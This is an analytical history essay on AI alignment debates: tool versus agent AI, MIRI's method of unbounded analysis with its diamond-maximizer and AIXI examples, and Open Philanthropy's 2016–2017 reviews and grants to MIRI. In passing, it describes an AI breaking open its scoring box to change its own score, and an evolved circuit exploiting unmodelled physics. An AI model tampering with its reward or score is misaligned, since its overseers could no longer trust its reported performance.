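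One commenter cited cryptography as a field where people sensibly demand proofs before using a program. Another replied that encryption schemes with thoroughly checked proofs still fail, because the proofs assume an idealized machine. A real processor takes measurable time to run and gives off heat and electromagnetic waves, and an attacker can use these to work out secret keys. Yudkowsky himself wrote that safety comes mostly from proving the right thing. A mathematical specification makes some assumptions easier to find, but the designer may still have left out something that matters.

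### Why other researchers had not proposed it

To show that SI had not been negligent, Yudkowsky listed people who had thought about AI without arriving at tool AI, including the pioneers John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. The leading AI textbook gave three and a half pages to Friendly AI and the risks of AI, and did not mention tools as an obvious solution. Ray Kurzweil's preferred solution was for humans to merge with AI, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's was to build AIs that value a certain kind of complexity in what they sense.

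The list is a fair answer to the charge of negligence, because no small institute can discuss every proposal, but it is weaker evidence that AI would be an agent. Most of these people were answering a different question, about what to do with powerful AI, and many had learned to think about AI in similar terms. If everyone in a field starts from the same picture of a rational agent, their agreement doesn't amount to many independent judgements.

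The list also omitted Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, two well-known AI researchers who, according to a commenter, both thought tool AI the most likely approach. Karnofsky had already noted that, in the comments under Yudkowsky's post *Dreams of Friendliness*, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, seemed to have something similar in mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) later traced the utility-directed agent to an idealized model of human decision makers.

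Yudkowsky had better evidence in ordinary software. Karnofsky thought that nearly all programs make suggestions to people, but Yudkowsky pointed out that people mostly notice the programs that interact with them. A computer reallocates memory without the user's permission, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval. Trading programs place orders in microseconds. In these cases, human advice takes too much time or effort or adds too little, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why AI developers wouldn't face the same trade-off.

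### From tools to agents

Karnofsky changed his mind about the importance of the distinction. In September 2016, while leading the funder Open Philanthropy, he explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) that he had once suspected experts ignored AI risk because they had a good argument against it. The tool–agent distinction had seemed a strong candidate for that argument. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, says that he then watched AI researchers respond to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and saw none of them use the distinction.

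This is the same kind of evidence as Yudkowsky's list, and it has the same weakness. Karnofsky also gave the technical reason that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, might make effective agents much easier to build than effective tools. Reinforcement learning and deep learning also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers, which he had previously thought would usually be possible. He did not give up on tools, but he now saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

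The essayist Gwern Branwen made the most detailed case that tools would give way to agents, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of his argument is that as AI gets faster, the human becomes the main delay, which gives economic competitors more reason to remove them. If a human takes up half the time needed for each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program could only double the system's speed. Human help can also lose its value. In chess games between teams that paired humans with computers, people at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 their mistakes increasingly caused losses.

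Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run will often learn more than one that can't. An agent can always limit itself to communicating, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This is a persuasive argument about ability, but it doesn't show that the agent would be as safe as the tool.

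It also uses a broader idea of an agent than Karnofsky's. Gwern counts many kinds of choice as agency, including a neural network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on. A system could have a lot of this kind of agency without a separate utility function or list of possible actions. The success of agents in Gwern's sense therefore wouldn't vindicate the architecture that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both discussing.

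When chatbots built on language models became popular, people revisited the old predictions. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, West (2023) credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in systems that generate text and images for people to use. But West thought Gwern's prediction was ultimately proving more accurate, because developers were already turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

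That trend has continued. By 2026 the strongest language models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Karnofsky was right that widely useful AI could arrive first as something that answers questions, but wrong to expect people to wait until they were very confident it was safe before letting it act. The economic pressure that Yudkowsky and Gwern described is a good explanation of why they didn't wait.

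Tallinn's "master" program also resembles what developers built, which is a loop that carries out the steps a language model writes and shows the model the results. Tallinn's loop would have maximized an explicit utility function, however, while developers usually give the model a task in ordinary language. Turning a system that reports into one that acts was as easy as both sides had expected, but developers had not built these systems from the other five steps of Karnofsky's program.

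Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, had raised a more basic doubt during the 2011 call. He thought it most likely that SI's concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". Karnofsky ended the emails by saying there was a very strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong for reasons nobody could foresee. These doubts look reasonable in hindsight, but in raising them, neither man identified a premise that anyone could drop or test. Tallinn answered that the danger was too great to wait for a better framework.

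## Choosing problems by imagining unlimited computing power

In 2012 Yudkowsky wanted people to describe an AI mathematically before they called it safe. By 2015 MIRI had a method for choosing which parts of such a description to work on first. In a MIRI essay that July, Nate Soares wrote that researchers should ask what they still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had unlimited computing power and a very easy goal.

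That question yields many problems, so Soares applied three filters. A problem had to be tractable, meaning that researchers could already do useful mathematics on it. It had to be uncrowded, meaning that people building more capable AI were unlikely to solve it along the way. It also had to be critical, meaning that people couldn't safely leave it to a machine, since an unreliable reasoner can't be trusted to design a reliable one. Soares expected little argument about the filters, but he considered it controversial to claim that the opening question leads to problems whose solutions will help with future AI software of any architecture.

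### Poe, Shannon and chess

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that seemed to play chess. He was right that a person was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no particular move has to follow from the last, and the opponent can do as he likes.

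In 1950, Claude Shannon showed how a machine could play chess perfectly by following every legal line of play to the end of the game and picking the best move. The number of lines is finite, because a game ends in a draw if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, but it is far too large for any real computer to search. Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later, and programmers needed several new ideas to get there.

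Yudkowsky's page on this method, *Unbounded analysis*, calls a program like Shannon's an unbounded solution, meaning one that works only with a physically impossible amount of computing power. Unbounded analysis is the study of such programs. Yudkowsky and Soares both concluded that anyone who can't write a program for an unlimited computer can't write one for a real computer either. Poe, for example, lacked the idea of a search tree, and a more powerful machine would not have given it to him.

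This logic is sound, since any program that works on a real computer would also work on a larger one. But people might still find a practical solution first, for example by training a system they don't understand. The logic also doesn't guarantee that the practical solution will resemble the one theorists wrote down. It did in chess, where Deep Blue searched a smaller version of Shannon's tree.

Soares gave other examples of theory preceding technology. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a general-purpose one, and Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes. These impressive precedents are all successes, and a fair estimate of the method's chances would also count the early theories that turned out to describe the wrong thing.

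### How to ask for diamond

MIRI's standard example was the Jupiter-sized computer whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky explained the choice of goal in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*. Human values are complicated and hard to write down, but the amount of diamond is just the number of carbon atoms with bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe, h, is then

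U(h) = Σ(c) T(c, h)

where c ranges over all the carbon atoms in h, and T(c, h) is the total time that atom c spends bonded in this way. If researchers can't design a program that maximizes even this, the complexity of human values can't be the only thing that makes alignment hard.

The obvious approach, replacing AIXI's reward with diamond, fails because AIXI's goal can refer only to its inputs, as Yudkowsky had told Karnofsky in 2012. An AIXI whose goal was to see pictures of diamonds would only have a reason to put pictures in front of its webcam.

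Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works through a fix called AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms, the kind physicists believed in before they knew about nuclei. Its model of the world represents each carbon atom as the number 6 followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. To measure the amount of diamond, the agent counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

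Our universe follows quantum mechanics, however, so every hypothesis the agent considers is false. The simplest one that fits its observations describes a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. The agent would therefore try to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside the simulation, and it's unclear what that would lead it to do in ours.

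A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and keep making diamond. But nobody knew how to write a general rule for translating a goal into a new model of the world. Such a rule would also have to settle borderline cases, such as whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon.

One reader of the Arbital page suspected that the example itself had created the problem. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it, which the reader considered a dead end even for diamond. If an AI could learn what "programmer" meant, it could presumably use the same ability to work out what a programmer was under a new theory of physics. The reader agreed that getting an agent to care about things in the real world was a real problem. But when pressed, everyone the reader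 had talked to at MIRI had fallen back on a subtler justification, which the reader had not seen fully worked out in public.

This is a strong criticism because it shows how simplifying a problem can introduce an assumption about how the AI is built. MIRI simplified the goal openly, but when a goal fits in one sentence, it is natural to assume that somebody will write that sentence into the machine. Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* later kept the task but dropped this assumption. Turner wanted to train an AI so that it ended up making lots of diamonds, even if it didn't maximize them.

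### Where the method put language

Soares imagined an indestructible box to show which problems brute force could already solve. The box displays a conversation and questions about it, then scores answers written in ordinary language for accuracy. He wrote that, with enough computing power, researchers could write a program that became very good at answering. The program would be a limited version of AIXI, with the score as its reward. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best-scoring plan would probably be to break it open and change the score.

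In this sense, Soares counted natural language and computer vision as solved by brute force. He divided AI's open problems into those that people could solve in principle but not in practice, and those that nobody could solve even in principle. MIRI worked on the second kind. In a footnote, he described deep learning as a powerful tool for the first kind, which he thought mattered for making AI more capable but was a lower priority for aligning highly capable systems.

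Together, these statements imply that practical progress in language was among the lower priorities for safety, though Soares did not draw that conclusion about language specifically. He wrote that in practice language was "nowhere near" solved. He did not predict whether powerful AI would come from work on language, or discuss what else a machine might learn while becoming good at answering questions.

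That last omission matters most because the method sorts tasks, and two systems that solve the same task can be very different. The brute-force solution to Soares's box is an agent that starts from nothing and searches for high scores. The practical solution turned out to be a network trained on a huge amount of human writing. That network can also explain what a diamond is. Once researchers had classed language as a problem they could solve in principle, the method gave them no reason to ask what the practical solution would be like, even though that was the system whose safety people would have to worry about.

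The sorting also depends on which resource researchers imagine they already have. Soares acknowledged in another footnote that one could ask whether building an aligned AI reduces to reliably predicting human behaviour, instead of assuming lots of computing power. Other people favoured this approach. Writing is a kind of human behaviour, and there is a great deal of it to learn from, so a researcher who started from that question would have had good reason to study systems that predict text.

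### The claim to work for any architecture

Probability theory is the best precedent for the kind of help Soares had in mind. Nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner, but an engineer who knows the theory can check whether a system gives some possibility a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. The check is useful for any design that handles uncertainty, including a neural network. Soares thought that large pieces of equally general theory were still missing, and that someone could find them before anyone knew what the first very powerful AI would look like.

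Yudkowsky gave four reasons for working with unlimited computing power. First, a simple setting exposes the confusing part of a problem. Second, an exact specification, such as AIXI's, makes flaws hard to explain away. Third, more capable agents may have fewer quirks, just as early chess programs had visible quirks but modern ones seem simply to make good moves. Fourth, the AI of the time was often too limited to show the behaviour that worried him, such as an agent reasoning about how to rewrite itself. When he wrote, these were good reasons to do some research of this kind, though whether the results would apply to every architecture depends on the problem.

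Soares sketches an AI that models, predicts and ranks, and notes in a footnote that these steps would overlap in a real system. For example, the system would have to let its rankings guide its predictions, or it would waste effort on obviously bad plans, and what it modelled in detail would depend on what it needed to predict. This correction is fair, but it doesn't address where the ranking comes from.

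In the diamond version, the third step is to find the carbon atoms in each predicted future and count the diamond. This is why Soares wanted "inspectable" models of the world and listed them as an open problem. The problem takes this form only if someone supplies a definition of diamond and the system applies it to what it knows. If a system learned its goals and concepts together during training, people would still have to worry about whether it cared about diamond, but they would not be writing a function to find diamond in its model. A theory of inspectable models could help them examine such a system, but they would not need one to finish writing a program.

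In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares replied to reviewers whom a funder had asked to assess MIRI's papers. Much of that work used formal logic, but he wrote that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. One reviewer expected future systems to rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb. Soares answered that if heuristics approximate a method that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. That is reasonable for heuristics that do approximate the method under study, but it doesn't show that a trained system's heuristics will approximate that method.

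Elsewhere in the same document, Soares wrote that one can think of the whole AI problem as choosing the action a that maximizes f(a), where f(a) measures how good the universe will be if the AI takes action a. The formula contains nothing about logic, neurons or computer chips, so in that sense it is independent of architecture. But it still describes a search over consequences, guided by a separate measure of goodness. So even his most general description contains two of the five premises.

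### Yudkowsky's warning signs

Yudkowsky knew that unbounded analysis could mislead its users. He distinguished unlimited computing power from other unrealistic assumptions: that an agent knows its environment perfectly, can simulate all of it, takes turns with it, and is separate from it except for inputs and outputs. The last of these, the Cartesian boundary, is the only one of the five architectural premises on his list. He also warned that results might not carry over to realistic systems, and that errors were more likely to survive because nobody could run the code.

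His basic safeguard was to ask "Can I write code yet?" He imagined a philosopher of chess who uses a symbol for the ideal goodness of each move. A programmer implementing the theory could write the code that displays the board and use random numbers as placeholders for goodness, but would get stuck on the function that is supposed to calculate it. Trying to write that function on a whiteboard would reveal the gap sooner. The test is good at finding undefined terms, but AIXI passes it easily, and so would any other fully specified agent, whether or not real AI has the same parts.

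Yudkowsky also described three signs that an analysis has gone wrong. One is that the theorist has simplified away the confusing part. Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that keeps its goals. A theorist could assume that the agent can simulate its successor exactly, but then the agent would have to be larger than its successor, so each generation would be weaker than the last. His remedy was to add what was left out as a new requirement. Here, the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

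This sign can expose a premise that makes a problem easier, such as the Cartesian boundary, because a solved problem becomes unsolved when a theorist removes the premise. But it can miss a false premise that makes a problem harder, because nothing seems to have been simplified away. If a researcher assumes that an AI starts without human knowledge, someone has to explain diamond to it from scratch, and she will feel that she has found a deep open problem.

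Another sign is a residual term that nobody can compute. A theorist who worries about falling anvils might write

value of an action = expected reward + X

where X is the value of everything the action does to the agent's own hardware. Without a way to calculate X, she has only given her confusion a name. But she must already know that the formula ignores the hardware, or she would not have added X. The sign can therefore remind her that a known gap is still open, but it can't reveal a gap that she hasn't noticed.

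Yudkowsky's standard could even have discouraged a useful idea. Suppose a theorist in 2015 had added a term for whatever goals a training process produced. Nobody could have computed that term, so by this standard the analysis would have failed and needed a better specification. The theorist might have done better to conclude that future AI would have goals nobody could specify in advance.

The third sign, a paper that is too easy to write, measures effort, but a paper can be very hard to write and still describe an agent unlike anything people will build. Yudkowsky did not treat difficulty as proof of success. In an email that Soares published with his 2016 comments, Yudkowsky wrote that hard-looking proofs showed where MIRI was "flailing around", and that the techniques people eventually used would probably have very simple cores. Researchers still had to judge for themselves whether a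 result had made them less confused. Soares likewise described choosing which problems to pursue as largely a matter of mathematical intuition, which he found hard to explain to outsiders.

Soares's own essay illustrates what such checks can miss. In 2002 the researchers Bird and Layzell used a program that mimics evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Soares pointed out that tests on a simulated board would have missed this if the simulation included only the features the engineers thought relevant. An idealized agent is also a simulation of this kind, so studying it more carefully is unlikely to reveal a feature its designers didn't think to include.

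### Cannell's objection

When Soares posted the essay on LessWrong, a commenter, Jacob Cannell, questioned the method itself. He suggested that if a problem looks impossible even with unlimited computing power, the assumptions behind it may be wrong. An agent with unlimited computing power would predict every branch of the far future, and someone would then have to define good and bad for each one. Children, by contrast, start with a small model of the world and simple values, and extend both together. Human DNA has no room for a complete set of adult values, so Cannell concluded that it must be possible to develop them this way.

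Soares replied that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because people can choose not to use it. This is correct about whether a solution exists, but Kaj Sotala, another commenter, argued that the assumption could still lead people to focus on the wrong question. AIXI can replace its whole picture of the world with one true model, which leads theorists to ask what happens when that model contains no carbon atoms. A limited system would keep several models and switch between them as needed. Sotala thought the useful question was how to make its detailed models match the concept of carbon in its simpler ones. He expected ordinary AI researchers to answer that by experiment, because they would need the answer to build any general AI. If so, the problem would not pass Soares's own "uncrowded" filter.

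Cannell agreed that he had meant the difficulty of finding the right algorithm. He added that the best solutions might be approximations too complicated to analyse formally, as they often are in computer graphics. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-made rules, could have said the same thing. Judea Pearl and others then found a general way to reason with probabilities, which replaced many of those rules. Cannell objected that the new theory had taken over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that expert systems had dominated most of the others until neural networks began to replace them.

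Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how to make an AI that builds its own model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain an algorithm, but he wondered whether Cannell expected the answer "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". That is close to what a developer would say today, so Soares had already stated the alternative to the fifth premise in 2015.

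Cannell didn't fully accept that answer either, because he thought the future programmer would know in detail what the networks were doing. A third commenter, David Krueger, was closer to what happened. He wrote that people understood training methods relatively well but not the solutions that training found, which were becoming more opaque.

Cannell also came close to rejecting the premise that an AI starts without human knowledge. He wrote that a diamond is a pattern in the human mind, so making a machine maximize diamond would require transferring much of a person's model of the world into it. He thought neural networks might lead to AIs that learned by imitating particular people and ended up with similar minds. He asked Soares whether a theory of safe AI would cover such artificial brains and, if not, which kinds of AI it would cover. Soares's claim to work for any architecture depended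 on the answer. Soares wrote that he didn't have time to respond to everything, and replied to the point about approximations instead.

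## The Open Philanthropy review of 2016 and 2017

Soares left some of Cannell's questions unanswered in 2015, but a year later he had a strong reason to answer similar ones, because the funder Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, had argued with Yudkowsky about tools and agents in 2012. He and his colleagues found MIRI's work so hard to judge that they organized the period's most thorough outside review of it.

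MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, all from agent foundations. In *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, its researchers had described their most tractable challenge as "finding an agent architecture that will reliably and autonomously pursue a set of objectives". They already assumed that somebody would design an agent and that it would have objectives.

Four of the results dealt with logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory gives the statement "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7" a probability of 0 or 1, because the answer follows from the definition of π. But nobody has computed that digit, so a sensible reasoner would give the statement a probability of about 1/10 and make sure that the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1. The remaining result, a paper on reflection, was about systems that reason about programs like themselves, such as software that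 installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe.

### Who answered which questions

Open Philanthropy recruited eight outside academics, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. It also used its own four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The advisers had recently written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two other researchers. That paper proposed safety problems that people could study in existing machine learning systems. The advisers therefore knew the subject well but favoured a rival approach.

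The two groups filled in different forms, which are included in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The academics judged whether each paper was new, correct and clear, and estimated how long a competent researcher would need to produce something similar. They also said whether each paper helped explain how to reason well with limited computing power. Open Philanthropy did not ask them whether the work would reduce the risks from AI.

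Open Philanthropy put that question to the advisers, asking whether the obstacle MIRI was trying to overcome was real, how far the paper helped, and how the work compared with other approaches to safety. It also asked them for the most likely ways in which the work could turn out to be relevant or irrelevant "to the safety of future [machine learning] systems". The last question is good for uncovering premises, because it is hard to answer without saying what kind of AI the work assumes. It also presupposes that future AI will use machine learning.

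Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, with many conversations at MIRI. He then met with Karnofsky, their colleague Nick Beckstead and the advisers for a day to compare impressions.

### What would make the work irrelevant

One adviser who reviewed the reflection paper doubted that people could prove strong claims about their AI systems, and thought they would probably have to build systems "trained to reason well but whose reliability is ultimately an empirical question". This view contradicts the fifth premise, that engineers specify the design rather than obtain it by training.

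A second adviser on the same paper expected future agents to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped, and added that people might build tools that aren't agents at all. According to a review of another paper, "Inductive Coherence", the work might matter if AI turned out radically different from "the natural extrapolation of deep RL" (reinforcement learning with large neural networks), or if computing power became almost unlimited.

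The first adviser also wrote that most safety research is useful only if people develop AI in a particular way. MIRI's assumptions seemed to the adviser moderately less plausible than the unstated ones behind some other safety work, but if they were true, the case for MIRI's research was significantly stronger. The adviser rated MIRI's research "fairly typical" in promise, which was much more favorable than the overall verdict.

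The advisers based their idea of the alternative on the AI systems of 2016. One suggested studying AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that had beaten a Go champion that year. AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning from each position. If it has a winning strategy from position s₂, and it can reach s₂ from s₁ in one move, it should rate s₁ as winning too. Researchers could test how consistently a program follows this rule, and how that changes as the program grows. In the published reviews, nobody considered an AI that gets most of its ability from human writing.

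The academics objected more to the role of computing power. "Inductive Coherence" describes a program M that takes a statement f and a number n and returns a probability M(n, f). As n grows, the probabilities converge and become consistent with the logical relations between statements. But the running time is doubly exponential in n. A program that needs 2^(2ⁿ) steps, for example, takes about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6. One academic pointed out that someone who has to decide soon can use only a small n, and has no assurance that M(n, f) is anywhere near its final value.

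A paper on learning from delayed answers drew a similar complaint. Its learner predicts the results of longer and longer computations. If the nth answer takes eⁿ steps to arrive, the learner has received only 13 answers after a million steps. One academic found it nearly self-defeating to assume unbounded computing power to answer a question that arises only because computing power is limited.

Soares replied that MIRI was starting from ideals that no computer can run, such as Solomonoff induction, and working towards more realistic methods. It was therefore not looking for practical algorithms, and any method that a computer could run at all was progress. This is a fair description of MIRI's method of starting with unlimited computing power, but it does little to reassure someone who doubts that the method will lead to the systems people will build.

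### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The paper on reflection was an exception, and its outside reviewer thought only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

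The advisers agreed most firmly, with a "strong consensus," that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrived within 20 years through deep learning. An adviser could accept this and still think the work valuable if transformative AI took longer or came from a different method.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. In September 2016 it gave $500,000 for one year instead. It still made a grant partly because it distrusted its own assessment of MIRI's research. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about it. Karnofsky and his colleagues also wanted some researchers to look for ways standard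 approaches could fail. They hoped MIRI's newer research on machine learning might be better, and they wanted to recognize its early work on the alignment problem and the time its staff had spent on the review.

### Soares's forecasts of the reviews

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave the probability that reviewers would call each piece of work bad, middling ("meh") or good:

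| Work and question | Bad | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence": academics | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| "Inductive Coherence": advisers, on progress by MIRI's standards | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| "Inductive Coherence": advisers, on importance for AI risk | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Delayed answers: academics | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Unfinished draft on optimal predictors: academics | 40% | 35% | 25% |
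| Reflection: academics | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Reflection: advisers, on progress by MIRI's standards | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Reflection: advisers, on importance for AI risk | 55% | 30% | 15% |

MIRI (2016) called the reviews generally negative and mostly in line with these forecasts, which Soares had made with low confidence. However, he had given the reflection paper only a 10% chance of a good verdict from academics, and it got the most favorable review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delayed answers incorrect, but one academic found several problems in the proof. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

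The forecasts show that Soares understood how the work looked to outsiders, but they aren't evidence that the outsiders were wrong, because MIRI had expected a poor reception whether or not it had made real progress.

One of his expectations does affect how much weight the verdict deserves. He thought most advisers would not feel they understood why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty. One adviser wrote that they weren't entirely sure what obstacles MIRI had in mind, then guessed at several. An adviser who has to guess at the argument for a paper's relevance can't refute it. But Dewey had 100 hours to ask about it, and he wasn't persuaded either.

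### What Soares thought the dispute was about

Soares answered the reviews point by point. He thought the value of this research depended little on whether people used an AI as a tool or as an agent, and he suspected a misunderstanding if anyone thought the problems didn't apply to tools. This is a good reply for logical uncertainty, because a program that only gives advice may still have to estimate the result of a calculation it has no time to finish. It is a weaker defence of research on how an agent should choose its actions.

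He told the adviser who expected rules of thumb that these inherit the faults of whatever they approximate. His argument relied on the paradoxes of self-reference, which can also arise in systems that aren't based on logic. He thought it important to know what separates reliable self-reference from the kind that fails. But he agreed with another adviser that a principled probabilistic reasoner probably wouldn't have the same problem, and noted that humans more or less manage to trust themselves.

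Soares's most important reply concerned the forecast that people would train AI systems without understanding how they reason. He saw no disagreement about how likely people were, by default, to have a principled understanding of the first smarter-than-human systems, and guessed that the disagreement was about how hard it would be to align those systems without it. He also thought he was more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI came first, a change he compared in size to the shift from expert systems to deep learning.

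For Soares, the fifth premise was a recommendation. An adviser who predicted that AI would come from training was describing the outcome Soares wanted to prevent. This is strong evidence against the idea that he failed to imagine trained systems. It also means his case depends on two claims that no reviewer had to assess directly: that the field could be redirected, and that trained systems are very hard to align. The first has fared badly, since the leading developers kept to deep learning. The second is still in dispute, and the commercial success of trained systems doesn't settle it.

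### Dewey's credences

Open Philanthropy had left most of its reasoning for a later write-up. Dewey (2017), *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, supplied much of it. All five results came from the part of the agenda called highly reliable agent design. Dewey described the aim of that work as a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and decide, perhaps a modified version of AIXI.

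He reconstructed MIRI's argument roughly as follows. Advanced AI will have an enormous effect, and people may eventually be unable to intervene. If its designers have no satisfying account of how it should reason, they will make many mistakes, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. They should therefore work out that account first.

Soares called this a decent summary but adjusted the last part. He expected a serious flaw to lead most often to an AI that didn't work or was obviously misaligned. He worried instead about mistakes in small, early choices that became very hard to undo. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later.

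Dewey agreed that AIXI was unsatisfying and that people should worry about an AI if nothing they knew about its workings gave them confidence in it. He doubted that MIRI's research would provide that confidence, and he put numbers on his doubts:

- 25% that the research would produce a description of reasoning that people could productively apply to advanced AI.
- 20% that, if the research matured while people did relatively little other alignment work, it would significantly help them build aligned AI by about the time anyone could build advanced AI.
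- 75% that other research, especially on training AI to reason from human data, was more promising.
- 10% that MIRI's research would be very helpful once he took that other research into account. He considered this the figure that mattered for funding.

He put question marks after the 25% and the 75%, and he expected some of his judgements to turn out badly calibrated.

The first figure was low because Dewey knew of no case in which a complete description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the obvious candidates. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought inspiration was much less than MIRI was promising. Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined existing ideas, such as tree search and a preference for simplicity. His preferred example was Bayesian probability,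 which engineers do use to justify and improve their methods.

Dewey also mentioned a neural network that learns to predict its future inputs. He wrote that one might in theory describe it as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that this description might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it might fail. Solomonoff induction is the predictive half of AIXI, and language models turned out to be this kind of network. Dewey used the comparison to question the value of the theory, and didn't ask what such a predictor would be like if it became very capable.

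His second figure was lower than the first because few AI researchers had taken up the work. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style had put them off. He believed this had happened with its research on decision theory, which he thought was good philosophy that few philosophers had noticed. But researchers had welcomed some of MIRI's other ideas, and the reviewers mostly seemed to have understood the papers they disliked.

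### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey preferred an alternative that came largely from Christiano. Developers would train an AI directly to reason as people do, using human demonstrations of reasoning and human approval of the AI's own steps. If this worked, a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The AI could also learn people's rules of thumb and sanity checks without anyone having to formalize them.

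Christiano argued that the AI wouldn't need a perfect model of human wishes. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to tell that they don't want to be killed or manipulated and would like the AI to ask when it is unsure. An AI that starts out roughly right can use people's answers to improve.

This proposal abandons two of the five premises, because the AI starts from human knowledge and gets its way of reasoning from training. Dewey recommended it because it suited the AI research of the time, and didn't describe it as a correction of hidden assumptions. He said he would be very surprised if researchers couldn't apply it to early advanced AI. Developers later trained language models on human writing and human feedback, but the first stage of that training is much closer to an approach Dewey had distinguished from his own, in which a system picks up its reasoning implicitly while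 learning to imitate behaviour.

One commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had examined it. The commenter estimated that it had received less than a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Christiano accepted the general point but replied that his approach was easier to criticize because he was already writing code for it. He also thought many of its problems would reappear in MIRI's approach. Solomonoff induction, for instance, can be unreliable in much the same ways as machine learning.

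Dewey admitted that very little work had been done on whether learned reasoning would stay safe in a system much more powerful than a human. He hoped that if a lack of theory was dangerous, some failures would appear in weaker systems first and serve as warnings, although he was fairly sure that others would not. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size. He thought someone should keep testing an idea with a 10% chance of being very helpful, particularly when few others would, but he was ambivalent about funding more of it.

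### The larger grant of 2017

Later that year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was not far below the sum Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016.

The main reason was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up during the first review. Two of the papers had each captured one part of good reasoning about mathematics. One method respected the logical relations between statements, and the other learned from patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in π. The simplest ways of achieving these had seemed incompatible, but logical induction did both. An outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety reviewed it very favourably. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also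 made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach.

Open Philanthropy remained sceptical that the research was valuable, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a more robust case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The new evidence concerned the quality of the mathematics and had little bearing on whether future AI would resemble the agents MIRI was studying. Open Philanthropy funded the work while still doubting its premises, which was reasonable given even a small chance of extremely valuable results.

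### What the review brought into the open

The fifth premise had now been stated and disputed in public documents, and the two sides knew fairly precisely where they differed. The advisers also questioned whether AI would be an agent, which Soares thought was irrelevant. Dewey listed the boundary between agent and world among the problems MIRI was already trying to solve, so that issue was already known.

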